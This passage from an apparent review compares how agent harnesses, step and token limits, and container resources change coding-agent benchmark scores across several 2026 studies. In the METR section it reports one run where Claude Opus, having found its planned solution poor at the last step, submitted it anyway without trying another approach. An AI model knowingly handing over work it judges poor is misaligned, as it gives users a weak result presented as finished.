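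Stopping rules determine which unfinished runs a harness cuts off, but many of those runs would have failed anyway. The third harness in Liu and Han's comparison, mini-SWE-agent, has bash as its only tool and doesn't trim the history. On 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its runs ended because the context window was full, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. Most of the 11 were on tasks that those harnesses also failed.

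A stopping rule can also affect what an agent does before it reaches the limit, if the agent knows about the rule. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a version of mini-SWE-agent limited to 120 commands. Its developers included a running count of commands in every observation because, without it, agents tended to explore until they reached the limit and submit nothing. They give this as a reason for the design and report no measured comparison, but it agrees with Gao and Peng's results with reminders.

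### Production harnesses with the same model

Production harnesses differ in all of these components at once. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each combination attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once:

| Harness | Qwen pass rate | MiniMax pass rate | Qwen tokens per solved task | MiniMax tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
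| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Across harnesses, the same model's pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while its tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 42. Vats and Golev conclude that the harness affects token use far more than success.

The token ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per run, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A model normally processes the instructions, tool descriptions and history again at every turn, and these alone usually exceed 750 tokens. Goose may therefore have left most of this repeated text out of its total. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK,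 which reports them in the same format.

The paper also describes a typical pattern of failure for each harness. For example, OpenHands-SDK often ran out of turns, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. Each pattern depends partly on the limits set in the experiment. OpenCode had no turn limit, so it could not run out of turns, whereas the other two harnesses were limited to 40.

Liu and Han compared the effect of switching harnesses with ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26% of tasks.

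No harness was consistently better. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode did worst of the three on the larger set of tasks. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both of its runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses solved between 36 and 38.

Costs for the same model differed by less than 10% in some cases and by a factor of three to four in others. Liu and Han trace the differences to the opening prompt, the amount of history the harness keeps and the number of steps, which correspond to p, k and n in the earlier token formula, np + kn(n − 1)/2. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent's take up 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall because it took 141 steps, while Claude Code took 104.

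### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR checked whether its fairly simple harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, lead it to underestimate models. It usually uses one of them to measure time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and executes the best. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex using GPT-5.

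METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Preliminary results had suggested that Opus does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each commercial harness with whichever of its own two seemed better for the model being tested.

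The trajectories did show differences in behaviour. In one Claude Code run, Opus wrote a four-step plan and discovered only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggests the model may be strongly inclined to tick off items and avoid reopening them. The harness may have contributed, since Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists for long tasks. Agents in Oota and colleagues' tests mostly departed from their stated plans, so this run shows a less common problem.

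One reason the commercial harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, showed no advantage in METR's tests may be that they are mainly for interactive work, in which a person can question a poor plan or answer an offer to do more. METR's tests have no such person, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended with such an offer anyway.

METR also considered whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. Raising the limit for Opus from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the measured time horizon.

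### Larger effects

Other comparisons find much larger gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses: ReAct; a design that plans first and then executes; and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On GAIA's Level 2 questions, accuracy varied between harnesses by up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 points for GPT-5.5.

Starace had registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The results did not support it, since Opus gained more from the structured designs on Level 2 than the smaller Claude models did. But several problems affect the size of the gap:

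- ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison with ReAct changes the tools as well as the loop.
- A software fault interrupted many Claude runs in the two structured harnesses. The gap for Opus is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out.
- Reasoning was switched off for every model, although reasoning might have made up for the lack of a separate planning stage.

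The largest gaps in scores between harnesses come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project that began with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) highlights the leaderboard's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which is built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Sonnet and GPT-5 both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both harnesses.

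Harnesses with more tools can also do worse than simple ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. No harness completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash did 29 points worse in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke working code more often in all three harnesses with more tools. The other three models stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent results in every harness but one.

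*How good is your harness?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effects of the harness and the language model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 results. It finds that choosing the best harness improves results about as much as choosing the best language model, and that some harnesses suit particular models better than others.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The comparisons differ in what they changed along with the harness:

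| Comparison | Tasks | Largest gap for one model | Main difference between the setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time-horizon tasks | Not significant | Simple and commercial harnesses |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 8 points | Production harnesses with similar prompts |
| Liu and Han | 45 | 14 points | Production harnesses, mostly with default settings |
| Lewis, Qwen3.6, large window | 169 | Under 1 point | Trimming and interventions |
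| Lewis, Qwen3.6, small window | 169 | 17 points | Trimming and interventions |
| Starace | 86 | 28 points | Structure of the loop and tools |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Small SWE-bench set | 48 points | Specialised and general harnesses |

Tests on small samples can miss a real harness effect or show one that doesn't exist. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. The gaps of up to 8 points that Vats and Golev found on 50 tasks could therefore reflect no effect or a fairly large one.

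Context pressure explains the difference between Lewis's results. The same features added 17 points for Qwen3.6 when the context window was small and nothing when it was large. A comparison can miss this kind of benefit if the tasks are short or the window is large.

Some large score gaps between harnesses reflect how well the researchers connected a harness to the benchmark. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the choice of harness shifted scores on Claw-SWE-Bench by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model (29.4 points). But Liu and Han point out that one harness on that benchmark scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a harness can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is.

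Tuning also affects results: a tuned harness can score much higher than a plain one but only slightly higher than another good one. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better harness code. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, its harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for Goose and 29.8% for mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, it beat the hand-built Terminus-Kira by less than 2 points.

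The choice of models affects the comparison as well. Let B be the score of model M in harness H. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of B into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + interaction

The first term is the variance between models after averaging over harnesses, and the second is the variance between harnesses after averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Vats and Golev's six pass rates give 9.0 for models, 5.6 for harnesses and 2.0 for the interaction, a total of 16.6.

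The formula has no separate term for chance, so chance can inflate all three parts. If 13% of outcomes changed on a rerun, as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, chance alone would produce a variance of about 11 among six scores, each on 50 tasks, so most of the 16.6 could be noise. *MedicalHarness* addresses this by adding a fourth part for variation between repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters at least as much as the model on long tasks, but they limit the claim to models of comparable ability. In their main example, the six best models on SWE-bench Pro differ by 4.9 points in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points when it moves to Claude Code. The restriction matters because including weaker models would widen the 4.9-point range without changing the 9.5-point gain.

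The interaction between model and harness may be the most important effect in practice. OpenCode ranked worst with one model and best with another, and bash alone helped the largest Nemotron model but more than halved the success of the smallest. Gringras found that some safety scores also depended on the pairing of model and harness. A developer choosing a harness therefore needs results for the model they plan to use.

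### Container resources

A score can also change when both the model and the harness stay the same. Coding agents install packages and run tests in a container, an isolated environment with its own memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels. These ranged from a strict limit, where the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, to no cap.

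The success rate was 6 points higher without a resource cap (p < 0.01). Up to three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success did not change significantly because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the allowance, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources must have let agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

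In one task to fit a statistical model, some agents start by installing many Python packages. If the container has little memory, it crashes during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents code the mathematics themselves with the standard library, which needs much less memory. The memory limit favours one strategy over another, as a step limit does.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Many gaps between leading agents are smaller than that.

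### What a report must state

A reader needs at least four facts about the budget to interpret an agent's score: the limit, its unit, whether the agent knew about it, and what happened when it ran out. Two of the 2026 papers on coding agents show how different the answers can be:

| | *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* |
|---|---|---|
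| Limit and unit | Two hours of tool execution per chain of 20 requests, with no cap on model calls | 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds per turn, for mini-SWE-agent |
| Information given to the agent | None about the budget | Number of commands used so far |
| At the limit | The whole chain counts as a failure | The harness scores whatever file the agent has left |

Changing only the step limit can reverse a ranking of agents. The limit's effect depends on the number of tool calls per step, whether the agent is told about the limit, and how partial work is scored. If several limits apply, a report of the results should list them all and give the share of runs that hit each one.

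The four facts are not enough to reproduce a result. Lewis recommends that reports also name the model, harness, tools and context policy, and state the rule for choosing the final result. For reasoning models, the context policy should include whether reasoning is kept between calls, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Exact versions matter too. *Meta-Harness* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the 81.8% reported for another agent, ForgeCode, on Terminal-Bench 2, using only the agent's public code.

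Benchmark organisers can enforce some test conditions. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must include five trials per task and may not override the time, processor, memory or storage limits. Anthropic recommends stating both a container's guaranteed resources and the higher limit at which the system kills it.

Any claim that one harness is better should come with a rerun of the same configuration, as Liu and Han recommend. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their larger task set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.
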